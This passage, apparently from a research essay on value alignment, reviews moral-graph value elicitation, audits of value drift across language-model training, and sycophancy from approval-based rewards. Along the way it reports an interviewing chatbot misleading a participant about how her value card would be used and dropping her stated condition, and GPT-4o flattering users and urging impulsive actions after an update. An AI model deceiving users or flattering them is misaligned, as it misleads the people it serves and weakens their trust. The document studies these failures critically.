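A chemistry student's life plan can help her choose between an explanation and the answers. If she wants to be a nurse, she will need the chemistry, so the explanation advances her plan, while the answers mainly save her an evening of work. If she is taking the course only because it is required, understanding it may matter much less. London and Heidari argue that their approach better distinguishes meaningful benefits from trivial ones.

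The approach also represents differences in what people can do with the same help, which a moral graph has no way to record. Two students may share the "Growing understanding" card, but if one is blind, an explanation that relies on a diagram expands only the other's capability set.

Power relations matter too. Suppose the student relies on the assistant so heavily that she can't pass exams without it. The company behind it could raise the price or withdraw the service, and she would have little choice but to accept. Political philosophers use the word "domination" for being exposed to such power, and many hold that it is bad even if nobody uses the power. London and Heidari use their model to define domination, along with exploitation and coercion. A value card could include signs of dependence among the things an assistant should watch for, but the moral graph does not represent who depends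 on whom.

This extra information is hard to collect, because a developer would have to know what each user could do with and without help, and someone would have to decide which functionings count. The simple rule also favours an assistant that offers both answers and explanations, since that gives the student the most options. The developer needs another basis for objecting to cheating, such as the contractualist question of what would happen if everyone did it. If every student got the answers, a pass would no longer show that anyone understood the material.

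### Whether the format favours some values

Edelman and colleagues want a thick model to leave the content of values open, and Taylor's definition allows very different values. For example, people who disagree about abortion can record a concern for the girl's autonomy, or for her access to older people with more life experience.

But the format isn't neutral between moral views. Some religious believers hold that they should obey a command because God gave it, regardless of what they find meaningful about obeying. The interview treats such a command as a rule and is designed to find a good behind it. In the trial, the winning value among those concerned with religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses the user's personal relationship with her faith and her own conscience. Someone who thinks conscience should submit to scripture could reasonably say the process had changed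 her view instead of finding its basis.

Klingefjord and colleagues can reply that ideological participants felt as well represented as anyone else. That is some evidence against the objection, but all of them were American, and the researchers leave open how the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

### Words supplied by the interviewer

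A chatbot that interviews people and writes their values cards can record its own suggestions as their values, a problem that Edelman and colleagues warn of in text-based systems. A transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish as a success shows how this can happen.

The participant began by calling abortion murder. Later, the chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she agreed, using almost the same words as the chatbot. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The card also listed feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned.

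She accepted the card on condition that it applied only to Christians, because helping people follow other religions would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was misleading, because the designers wanted to combine everyone's cards to guide a shared model. She repeated her condition twice more. The chatbot thanked her and submitted the card, which turned a slogan into a more specific value but left out the limit she cared about most.

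One transcript isn't enough to show how often this happens. The approval figures aren't enough either, because people can prefer one description of themselves to another even when it is no more accurate, as they did with the edited film profiles. In the moral graph trial, about 485 people reached a card and the final graph had 85 values, so most participants probably ended up with a card first written for someone else. Yet 95% felt that the card they had after duplicates were removed represented them well. This may be because Americans share many values or because the cards are easy to agree with.

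A developer could find out by offering participants a well-written card from an unrelated interview and seeing how many accept it. The developer could also have a different model interview the same people a month later. If the two sets of cards disagree, much of their content probably came from the interviewers.

### How "wiser" gets decided

Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want to average values or pick the most popular ones. But people still vote on the links, and in the paper a majority is enough to create one. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule: drop a link if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are widely scattered. The institute removed only two of 71 candidate links because of disagreement about direction. The later paper reports that the share of unresolved conflicts is about 4%.

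These figures suggest remarkable agreement, but few people voted on each link. Each participant judged three stories, so there were at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 links. If a fifth of Americans rejected a link, a random group of 15 would include two or fewer people who rejected it about 40% of the time. The groups weren't random either, because the system showed people stories related to their own values. This may have made the voters better informed, but it also makes the results weaker evidence of agreement across the country.

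The stories could also create agreement, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. To measure this, they could show other participants a story with the values reversed, in which the tutor learns that worried students need relief more than another explanation. If most readers of each story think the tutor became wiser, they are responding to the writing. The researchers suggest eventually replacing generated stories with real ones from users' conversations.

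The Meaning Alignment Institute answers the charge of majority rule mainly by arguing that most conflicts between values are illusions. People may be repeating slogans, thinking of different contexts, or missing a third value that both sides would accept as wiser. The Institute reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat chose different values but agreed that a third was wiser. But each case needs only one person from each party, so these cases don't show that such agreement is typical, only that it is possible.

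Some conflicts will remain even when reasons are recorded. *Mission Impossible* argues that when groups make coherent but opposed moral judgements about the same action in the same context, no single meaningful policy can satisfy them all. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts are about power and that no value can balance the two sides. For these cases, they suggest separate models for different groups or an ordinary vote.

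A dispute can still affect the assistant's behaviour when the disputed link is left out of the graph. PageRank scores both cards using their other links, and if the scores are close, the model has to use its own discretion. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that combining people's views still requires moral commitments but moves them elsewhere, often out of sight. In a moral graph, these commitments are in the definition of "wiser", the generated stories and the choice of PageRank. Voters answer a better question than which value they like most, but majorities still decide much of the result.

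### Models trained on recorded reasons

The 2024 paper does not include a model trained on a moral graph. To show how such a graph might guide an assistant, one of the researchers chatted with a version of GPT-4 that retrieved relevant cards. The chat was about a child who didn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. The researchers wrote that they were training a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it.

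The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024) describes a small model that the institute released. The developers had a language model work out what to attend to in harmful, distressing or exploratory questions and write replies accordingly, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on this material with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The trained model labels parts of its replies with the consideration they are meant to reflect. It might, for instance, label a suggestion to try extreme sports with the feeling of being fully alive. The labels don't show whether a consideration actually influenced the reply.

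The release includes no evaluation or paper. The training conversations were synthetic, so even a good result would not have shown that reasons collected from people improve a model. Klingefjord's grant proposal for this line of work, *Wise AI*, included plans for an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper, but the project's final report gives no results. There appears to be no published test of a model trained on a moral graph.

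*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing whether training on people's reasons helps. It tested prompts that made models reason explicitly about moral questions, including one based on Schwartz's values and care ethics, and found consistent benefits across four datasets. This suggests that structured reasoning can help a model reach the expected moral judgement. But the researchers supplied the structure in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about training on reasons that people have given.

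To test that, a developer could train one copy of a model on replies paired with the value cards that guided them, and another on the same replies with the cards shuffled between contexts. Both copies would see the same replies and cards, but only the first could learn which reason applies where. The developer would then ask people who hadn't contributed cards to judge the models' replies in new situations, without telling them which model wrote each one. If the models did equally well, the expense of interviewing people about their reasons would be hard to justify.

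## Checking what survives language-model training

Comparisons, principles and value cards affect an assistant only through training, which can weaken the values they record, exaggerate them or replace them with something else. Testing the finished assistant may show that the values changed, but not at which stage. Researchers have therefore begun to measure values at each stage: in the data, in the starting model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), after preference optimisation, and in smaller models trained on a larger model's output.

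### Auditing the data

A developer can audit a dataset before training a model on it. Obi, Pant and colleagues proposed a technique for finding the human values in RLHF datasets in *Value Imprint* (2024), and Movva, Milli and colleagues worked on readable descriptions of preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026). Bhatia and colleagues cite both as evidence that the two answers in a preference pair usually differ little in the values they express.

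Their own audit starts from 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and climate action. They searched each dataset for entries that closely resembled one of the questions, then used GPT-4o to classify each entry as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. They represent an entry's stance as GPT-4o's probabilities for the three labels. For example, an entry about immigration with a stance of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) probably supports it.

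Two popular SFT datasets differ widely in the stances their responses take. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72.3% of the relevant entries were neutral. In Alpaca, which an older OpenAI model wrote from a small set of human examples, 67% were supportive. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances are a side effect. The neutral label covers both refusals and balanced answers, which made up 62% and 38% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat entries.

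For preference data, the useful measure is the value gap, the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the rejected one at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the distance is

√((0.2 − 0.1)² + (0.7 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.1)²) ≈ 0.14,

while a pair with one fully supportive and one fully opposed answer has the maximum distance of about 1.41. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used preference datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. A pair of this kind in the exam case would contain two explanations, one of them clearer, and would carry no information about whether the assistant should have given the answers.

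The audit can find gaps only on the topics it covers. Two HH-RLHF answers might differ sharply on whether to help with a burglary and still express the same view of immigration. A small gap on 11 political topics is therefore weak evidence about honesty or harm.

### What a reward model gets from its starting model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the reward model keeps the starting model's values. They examined ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama and four from Google's Gemma.

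Each reward model scored single words as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked about the best thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked about the worst. The 263 words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to other people. The researchers ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of agency and communion words.

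On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on negative questions, as it should if the ranks reflect approval. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) were 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random result from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

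The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is one of degree, because both averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on positive questions, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those differences may have more to do with how readily each family uses the words than with its values.

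The ten models also differed in size and training data, so Christian and colleagues looked directly at the underlying language models. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each of 82 nouns as an answer. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-trained and the pretrained versions, so it was present before any training on preferences.

They also used the idea behind DPO, that the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. If *p* is Gemma's probability for a word and *q* is Llama's, log *q* − log *p* is the reward that would turn Gemma's answers into Llama's. But this ratio can be enormous for meaningless words that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

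score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

Suppose the probability of "Freedom" is 2% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. The score is 0.26 × log 25, or about 0.84. A junk word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a hundred million has a larger log ratio, 9.2 against 3.2, but a score of practically zero. With the models' actual probabilities for the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so these results give no reason to expect it to disappear in larger models.

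### How much preference data narrows the gap

To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference between the two models was widest at the start, shrank over roughly the first third of training, and then levelled off without closing.

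The researchers repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the difference, but mitigating it took around 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the comparisons mattered little.

However, a developer shouldn't treat 100,000 as a safe threshold. The researchers also trained a reward model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and its preference for communion over agency remained distinct from Llama's even with the most data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second team trained its models with a penalty that preserves the starting model's ability to write and may also preserve its values.

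One-word answers are also unlike what an assistant normally writes. A reward model could rank "freedom" above "love" and still score a long reply to a student sensibly. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers, found by automated search, followed the same pattern, but they call this evidence preliminary. It seems safest to conclude that choosing a starting model partly means choosing values, and that a developer can test for this before collecting any comparisons.

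### Supervised fine-tuning sets the stance

Bhatia and colleagues followed language models through later training. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca, and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint answered the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the researchers averaged the results to get the model's probability of taking each stance on each topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 replies.

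They call a change in these probabilities value drift and measure it in two ways. Drift magnitude is the probability at the end of a stage minus the probability at the start. Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps completed before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

Models' stances changed early in SFT and depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. Developers who picked one of these datasets for its general quality would have unintentionally changed their model's political stances.

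### Does preference data change little?

The next step was preference optimisation on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF with one of three methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual algorithm for RLHF. The others were DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant that needs no reference model. The researchers conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Their table for UltraFeedback gives these changes in the probability of support:

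| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Only some of these figures are "minimal." A rise of 0.27 means about one more reply in four supports climate action. This is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca added to support for immigration, which the researchers count as evidence that SFT matters. DPO also changed the replies more than its small figures show. It reduced the share of neutral replies by 0.10 to 0.13, but on immigration and climate most of that share went to opposition.

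Neutrality fell in all nine cases, possibly because the trained models refused less often. Much of WildChat's neutrality consists of refusals. If raters prefer answers that engage with the question, a model trained on their choices will refuse less and take sides more often, even though no comparison rewarded a particular side. The drop in neutrality would then reflect a change in style rather than stance. The researchers could test this by counting refusals separately in the model's replies, as they did in the data.

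### Comparisons that disagree about values

To find out whether the methods or the data limited the drift, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. A language model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing answer was.

The table shows how the probability of the winning stance changed for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat, averaged here over the 11 topics.

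| Winning stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Opposition | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.49 |

Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stances a lot when the compared responses take different stances. The researchers say DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards and goes only partway towards one it doesn't. That fits Qwen 3 4B, for which the corresponding averages are 0.44 and 0.23, but not Llama on abortion, where DPO raised opposition by 0.90, close to the largest rise possible.

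The researchers attribute the differences between methods to the training objectives. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model did allow more drift, and SimPO largely stops adjusting the model once the winning answer leads by a set margin. But the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, so the comparison is realistic, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of larger steps.

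### A majority that grows in training

In these experiments one side won every comparison, but real datasets contain a mixture of views. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using questions from surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

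The researchers trained on half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways, and held back the other half. They made 11 versions of the training data, in which the share of answers matching the first group's ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three open base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, along five paths. One path used only SFT, and the other four followed SFT with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the better answers in a sampled batch), or both in either order. In the main experiment, the earlier stages used balanced data and only the last stage used the mixture being tested.

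The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one of the two groups:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

Amplification is how much further the agreement score is from 0.5 than the training mixture *p* was, on the same side. It equals agreement − *p* when *p* is above 0.5, and *p* − agreement when *p* is below 0.5.

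Suppose 70% of the training answers match Democrats. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the usual Democratic answer 85 times, the usual Republican answer 10 times and some other answer 5 times. Its agreement score is 85/95, or about 0.89, and amplification is 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19. If it gives the Democratic answer 52 times and the Republican answer 33 times on other questions, agreement is 52/85, or about 0.61, and amplification is −0.09. The model still leans towards Democrats on those questions, but less than its training data did.

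The next table averages the published amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, in percentage points. Since agreement must be between 0 and 1, the highest possible average is 25.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
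| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On average, all five paths amplified the majority on covered questions. Liu and colleagues write that every model and attribute did so, but one of the 45 individual scores, Qwen's on education after SFT, GRPO and DPO, was negative (−5.7). On held-back questions, the models still moved towards the majority's views, but nearly always by less than expected from the mixture.

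### Why the majority gains

Part of the amplification probably comes from the researchers recording only the model's most likely answer. If 70% of the reworded copies of a question have the Democratic answer, a model that learned this perfectly would give that answer a probability of 0.7. But its most likely answer to every question would be the Democratic one, so it would score 1.

They recognised this problem and calculated a second agreement score from the model's full probabilities. This score compares how close those probabilities are to each group's actual spread of answers. Amplification persisted on covered questions, though it was smaller on every path and fell most for SFT. They conclude that picking the most likely answer doesn't cause the amplification.

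That conclusion seems too strong, because the groups often differ much less than the training data did. For instance, suppose a question has two options, and 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose "yes". A model that says "yes" with probability 0.7, exactly matching a 70–30 training mixture, is 0.15 away from Democrats and 0.25 away from Republicans. The second score is

½ + (0.25 − 0.15) / (2 × 0.10) = 1.

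So it also gives the maximum to a model that merely copied its training data. A cleaner test would compare the model's probabilities with the mixture itself.

It may not matter to users which explanation is right, because an assistant normally gives one reply. If it always picks the more likely reply, a 70% majority in the data becomes close to 100% of what people read.

The researchers trained another set of models to write out their reasoning before choosing, which largely removed the amplification of the majority preference. These models' agreement scores roughly followed the mixture in the training data. They still learned the preference, and they leaned further toward it when the majority in the data was larger. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the results for direct answers may overstate how much those assistants amplify a majority.

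### Removing a preference later

Liu and colleagues tested which kind of further training removes an unwanted lean from a model. They made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that gave almost only Republican answers to one that gave almost only Democratic ones, and trained each further on every mixture.

After a second round of SFT, the model treated the parties equally when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic, whatever its starting lean. The same was true of the other two base models. After DPO on balanced data, by contrast, the models stayed close to their starting lean, and a strong lean disappeared only when the new data clearly favoured the other party.

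With both DPO and GRPO, some models never reached equality on any mixture. When GRPO came last, this happened to 4 of 11 starting versions of Llama, 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo, even though this path had the least amplification. A stage that adds little imbalance can therefore be the worst at removing imbalance left by an earlier stage.

Learning rates also complicate this comparison. SFT used a rate 40 times higher than DPO or GRPO did, so it may reset preferences partly because it takes larger steps. A second SFT at a much lower rate might leave more of the old preference in place.

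Two models with the same final score can also differ in how easily an earlier party preference returns. The researchers tested 297 versions of Llama with different training histories. In one test, they halved the change made by the last training stage. In two-stage models whose last stage had reversed an earlier party preference, about half of the answers switched back (59% in models turned from Republican to Democratic, and 48% in those turned the other way). Where both stages had favoured the same party, at most 1% switched.

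The pattern was different when models were told to disregard the question and pick the other party's answer. Two-stage models that had learned a Democratic lean from a neutral start switched 39% of the time, compared with 14% for those that had been Democratic from the start. A final agreement score therefore doesn't measure how easily a model's answers can be changed. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it further could bring back a preference that its developer thought was gone.

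### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger one, the teacher, which is known as distillation. Training on WildChat has a similar effect, because its replies came from GPT-3.5 and models trained on them pick up GPT-3.5's refusals. In that case, the transferred stance is visible in the text.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a preference can also pass through text that contains no opinions. They chose pairs of teachers with opposite leanings, such as one that mostly gave Democratic answers and one that mostly gave Republican ones. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Students then trained on those answers alone.

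The measure was the gap between the two students' agreement scores. If the student of the Democratic-leaning teacher scores 0.56 and the other student 0.48, the gap is 0.08. The gap was positive for every training path, test set, student model and pair of groups in the reported results, even on survey questions the teachers had never trained on. It varied most with the teacher's training path, and was largest after SFT and GRPO and smallest after SFT and DPO.

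Transfer occurred with the mathematics problems, where the teacher wrote out its solution, as well as with the two test sets that called for only an option label. This suggests that the students did more than copy a habit of picking certain labels. How a preference gets into a solution to an arithmetic problem remains unexplained. The teachers had trained only on survey opinions, and their answers made some students worse at the tasks, so a well-trained teacher might pass on more or less of its preference.

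Filtering political content out of a distillation dataset is therefore not enough, and neither is checking that the student performs well. In the same study, scores on eight standard ability tests didn't change systematically with the opinion mixture, and measures of social bias didn't consistently vary with it. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the student's political lean.

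### How the results fit together

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation usually changes stances modestly, while Liu and colleagues found that DPO amplifies a majority about as strongly as SFT does. Most of this difference comes from the data. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' study set one group's answer against the other's, as in Bhatia and colleagues' artificial dataset. Ordinary preference pairs rarely contain such a contrast. DPO thus seems to change a model's stances substantially only when the paired answers differ widely in values and the preferred ones come mostly from one side.

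The finding that SFT has a strong influence is also in some tension with the finding that pretraining has a lasting one, but both can be true because the researchers measured different things. SFT data with many replies about immigration can quickly change a model's replies about immigration. Comparisons about style provide little training signal to change how a reward model ranks "freedom" and "love". None of these studies followed one value from pretraining through to a finished assistant, so the relative size of the two influences is unknown.

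All three studies also use rough stand-ins for values. Like a preference, a stance on immigration leaves out the reason for it, and a group's most common answer omits members who disagree. The survey questions are American and date from 2017 to 2021.

The researchers trained models that anyone can inspect, with at most 8 billion parameters. Companies do not publish the full training pipelines of their most capable models, which may include far more data, more stages and different settings. Bhatia and colleagues cite one piece of evidence from such a model, the 2026 post *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* by Engels, Conmy and colleagues, as a sign that the pattern extends beyond value stances. But outsiders can't repeat the stage-by-stage measurements on Gemini. For now, companies have to do such audits themselves or give an auditor access to their checkpoints.

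### An audit on one set of questions

An audit can show where a change occurred only if it applies the same test at every stage. If a developer checks the data for politeness, the reward model for accuracy and the assistant for political balance, they can't compare the results. A developer could use the following procedure to check whether training preserves the rule that an assistant should explain assessed work without giving the answers.

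1. Write several hundred requests before training. Some should resemble the training data and some should not, because the two kinds gave very different results in the survey experiments. Include requests where the reason behind the rule calls for a different reply, such as a teacher who wants an answer key.
2. Classify the relevant entries in each dataset. For SFT, count how many follow the rule. For comparisons, count this separately for preferred and rejected answers, since the difference between them is the value gap.
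3. Save a checkpoint after every stage and give each one the full set of requests, several times each, with the same wording, settings and judge. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels, and count refusals separately.
4. Test the finished assistant with and without reasoning, and under pressure from users. If the developer plans to distil it, test each student too.

The pretrained model needs a different test because it may not respond to requests in a usable way. The three base models in the survey experiments picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, whatever the question. A developer can instead compare the probabilities that the base model gives to two prepared replies, as was done for "freedom" and "love", and repeat the comparison on later checkpoints.

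Suppose the audit produces these invented figures for requests from students:

| Where measured | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples that explain | 70% | – |
| Replies after SFT that explain | 88% | 62% |
| Preferred answers that explain | 71% | – |
| Rejected answers that explain | 69% | – |
| Replies after DPO that explain | 87% | 63% |

With 200 requests in each column, chance could move a figure by about five to seven points either way. The rise from 70% to 88% is too large to be chance, so SFT exaggerated the pattern in its examples. The changes after DPO are well within the range of chance, as expected when preferred and rejected answers follow the rule almost equally often. More comparisons of the same kind would be unlikely to raise the 63% figure. The developer would do better to add SFT examples of the missing kinds of request, or comparisons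 in which only one answer follows the rule.

The developer should count teachers' requests separately. If the assistant also withholds the answer key from 85% of teachers, the developer should first check whether the training data included the reason for the rule.

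## How the stored form changes behaviour

An audit can show whether training preserved what a developer stored, but not whether storing something else would have led to better behaviour. Testing that requires changing only the stored form and comparing the system's output and its effects on people. Researchers have done this with social media feeds and thousands of users. For assistants, the best-known evidence is a company's account of an update that went wrong, which is weaker because several things changed at once.

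### Approval as a reward

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. An assistant can learn it without anyone meaning to teach it. Suppose a student asks whether her essay, which rests on a mistake, is ready to hand in. One reply points out the mistake and another praises the essay. If students press thumbs-up more often for praise, a system that stores only the button press will treat praise as the better reply. The press doesn't show whether she liked the reply because it was right or because it was pleasant. She also presses it before her teacher has marked the essay, so her rating can't take the mark into account.

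Developers usually mix approval with other signals, so a little flattery in the data need not decide the outcome. But small additions can combine badly. Suppose the main reward puts criticism 0.5 ahead of praise, and the developer adds two new signals that each favour praise by 0.3. With either one alone, criticism still leads by 0.2. With both, praise leads by 0.1. If the starting model writes each reply half the time, the formula for the trained model gives

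P(criticism) = σ(lead of criticism / *λ*).

At *λ* = 0.1, the assistant criticises the essay 99% of the time with the main reward alone, 88% with one added signal and 27% with both. A developer who tested the signals separately would see two modest declines and miss that, together, they usually stop the assistant from criticising the essay. A slight preference in the reward can become a strong one in the output, as can also happen with majority opinions in training data.

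### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

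OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable replies. Memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

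Before launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model, but a test that measures approval can't show that approval is the wrong thing to reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

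OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but one of the company's rewards encouraged it.

OpenAI gives no results comparing versions of the model with and without the thumbs data, so we can't tell from its account how much that signal contributed. The explanation is plausible, and OpenAI admits to decisions that reflect badly on it, but the company is diagnosing its own mistake. The episode is good evidence of how sycophancy can get past a developer's checks, but GPT-4o is several generations old, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how much current assistants flatter users.

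### Separating flattery from ignorance

A controlled test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether approval counts towards the reward. The developer would then ask both copies questions with known answers, once without a hint and once with the user stating a wrong answer. These invented figures show the percentage of correct replies.

| Training | No opinion stated | User states a wrong answer |
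|---|---|---|
| Without the approval signal | 90 | 84 |
| With the approval signal | 90 | 61 |

Both copies miss 10% of the questions when nobody has stated an opinion. These errors reflect limited capability, since there is nobody to agree with. The first copy's further drop of 6 points is sycophancy from another source, perhaps the raters' comparisons. The approval signal accounts for the remaining 23 points. If the scores in the left-hand column had also fallen, the model would have become worse overall, and flattery would explain only part of the change.

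Because requests for advice have no answer key, a developer can test an assistant by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side, and counting how often it agrees with whoever is telling the story. If it sides with both people, it can't be judging the quarrel on its merits.

Even a clear result in this test doesn't prove that the stored form caused the flattery, because the developer may have given approval too much weight. The developer can check this by retraining with several different weights. If one of them stops the flattery and still makes the assistant respond to justified complaints, the original weight was the problem. If none does both, the likely reason is that a thumbs-down for a false answer and a thumbs-down for an unwelcome truth look identical in the data. Asking users why they pressed the button could then help.

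Business incentives affect a different stage, the decision to launch. A company may know that its assistant flatters users and release it anyway because those users keep coming back. At OpenAI, people chose to trust the user tests over the expert testers, and a better reward signal would not have made that choice for them.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Researchers can experiment on a feed without the platform's help by using a browser extension to reorder posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the American election campaign and described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in 2025.

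A language model identified political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers acted on posts that expressed at least four of the eight, called hostile posts here. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The 1,256 people who completed the study took part in one of two experiments. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group. In the second, with 529, it took hostile posts that fitted a person's own politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them into that person's feed. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed the same. The study lasted ten days, with re-ranking on the last seven.

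Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. The two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as expected, which makes the result more convincing. About three quarters of participants also reported noticing no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

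In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad, again on a 100-point scale. A survey the day after the experiment ended found no significant difference in emotions, and it was too early to show how long the warmer feelings lasted. Walter Beckwith's summary for the publisher of *Science*, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, says it is unknown whether those feelings persist.

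The effect on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts, though the differences were in the expected direction. The Decoder reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Both accounts can be right if cleaner feeds reduced engagement by a small amount. Someone who scrolls less can also give fewer likes while still liking the same share of the posts they see.

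### Five rankers on three platforms

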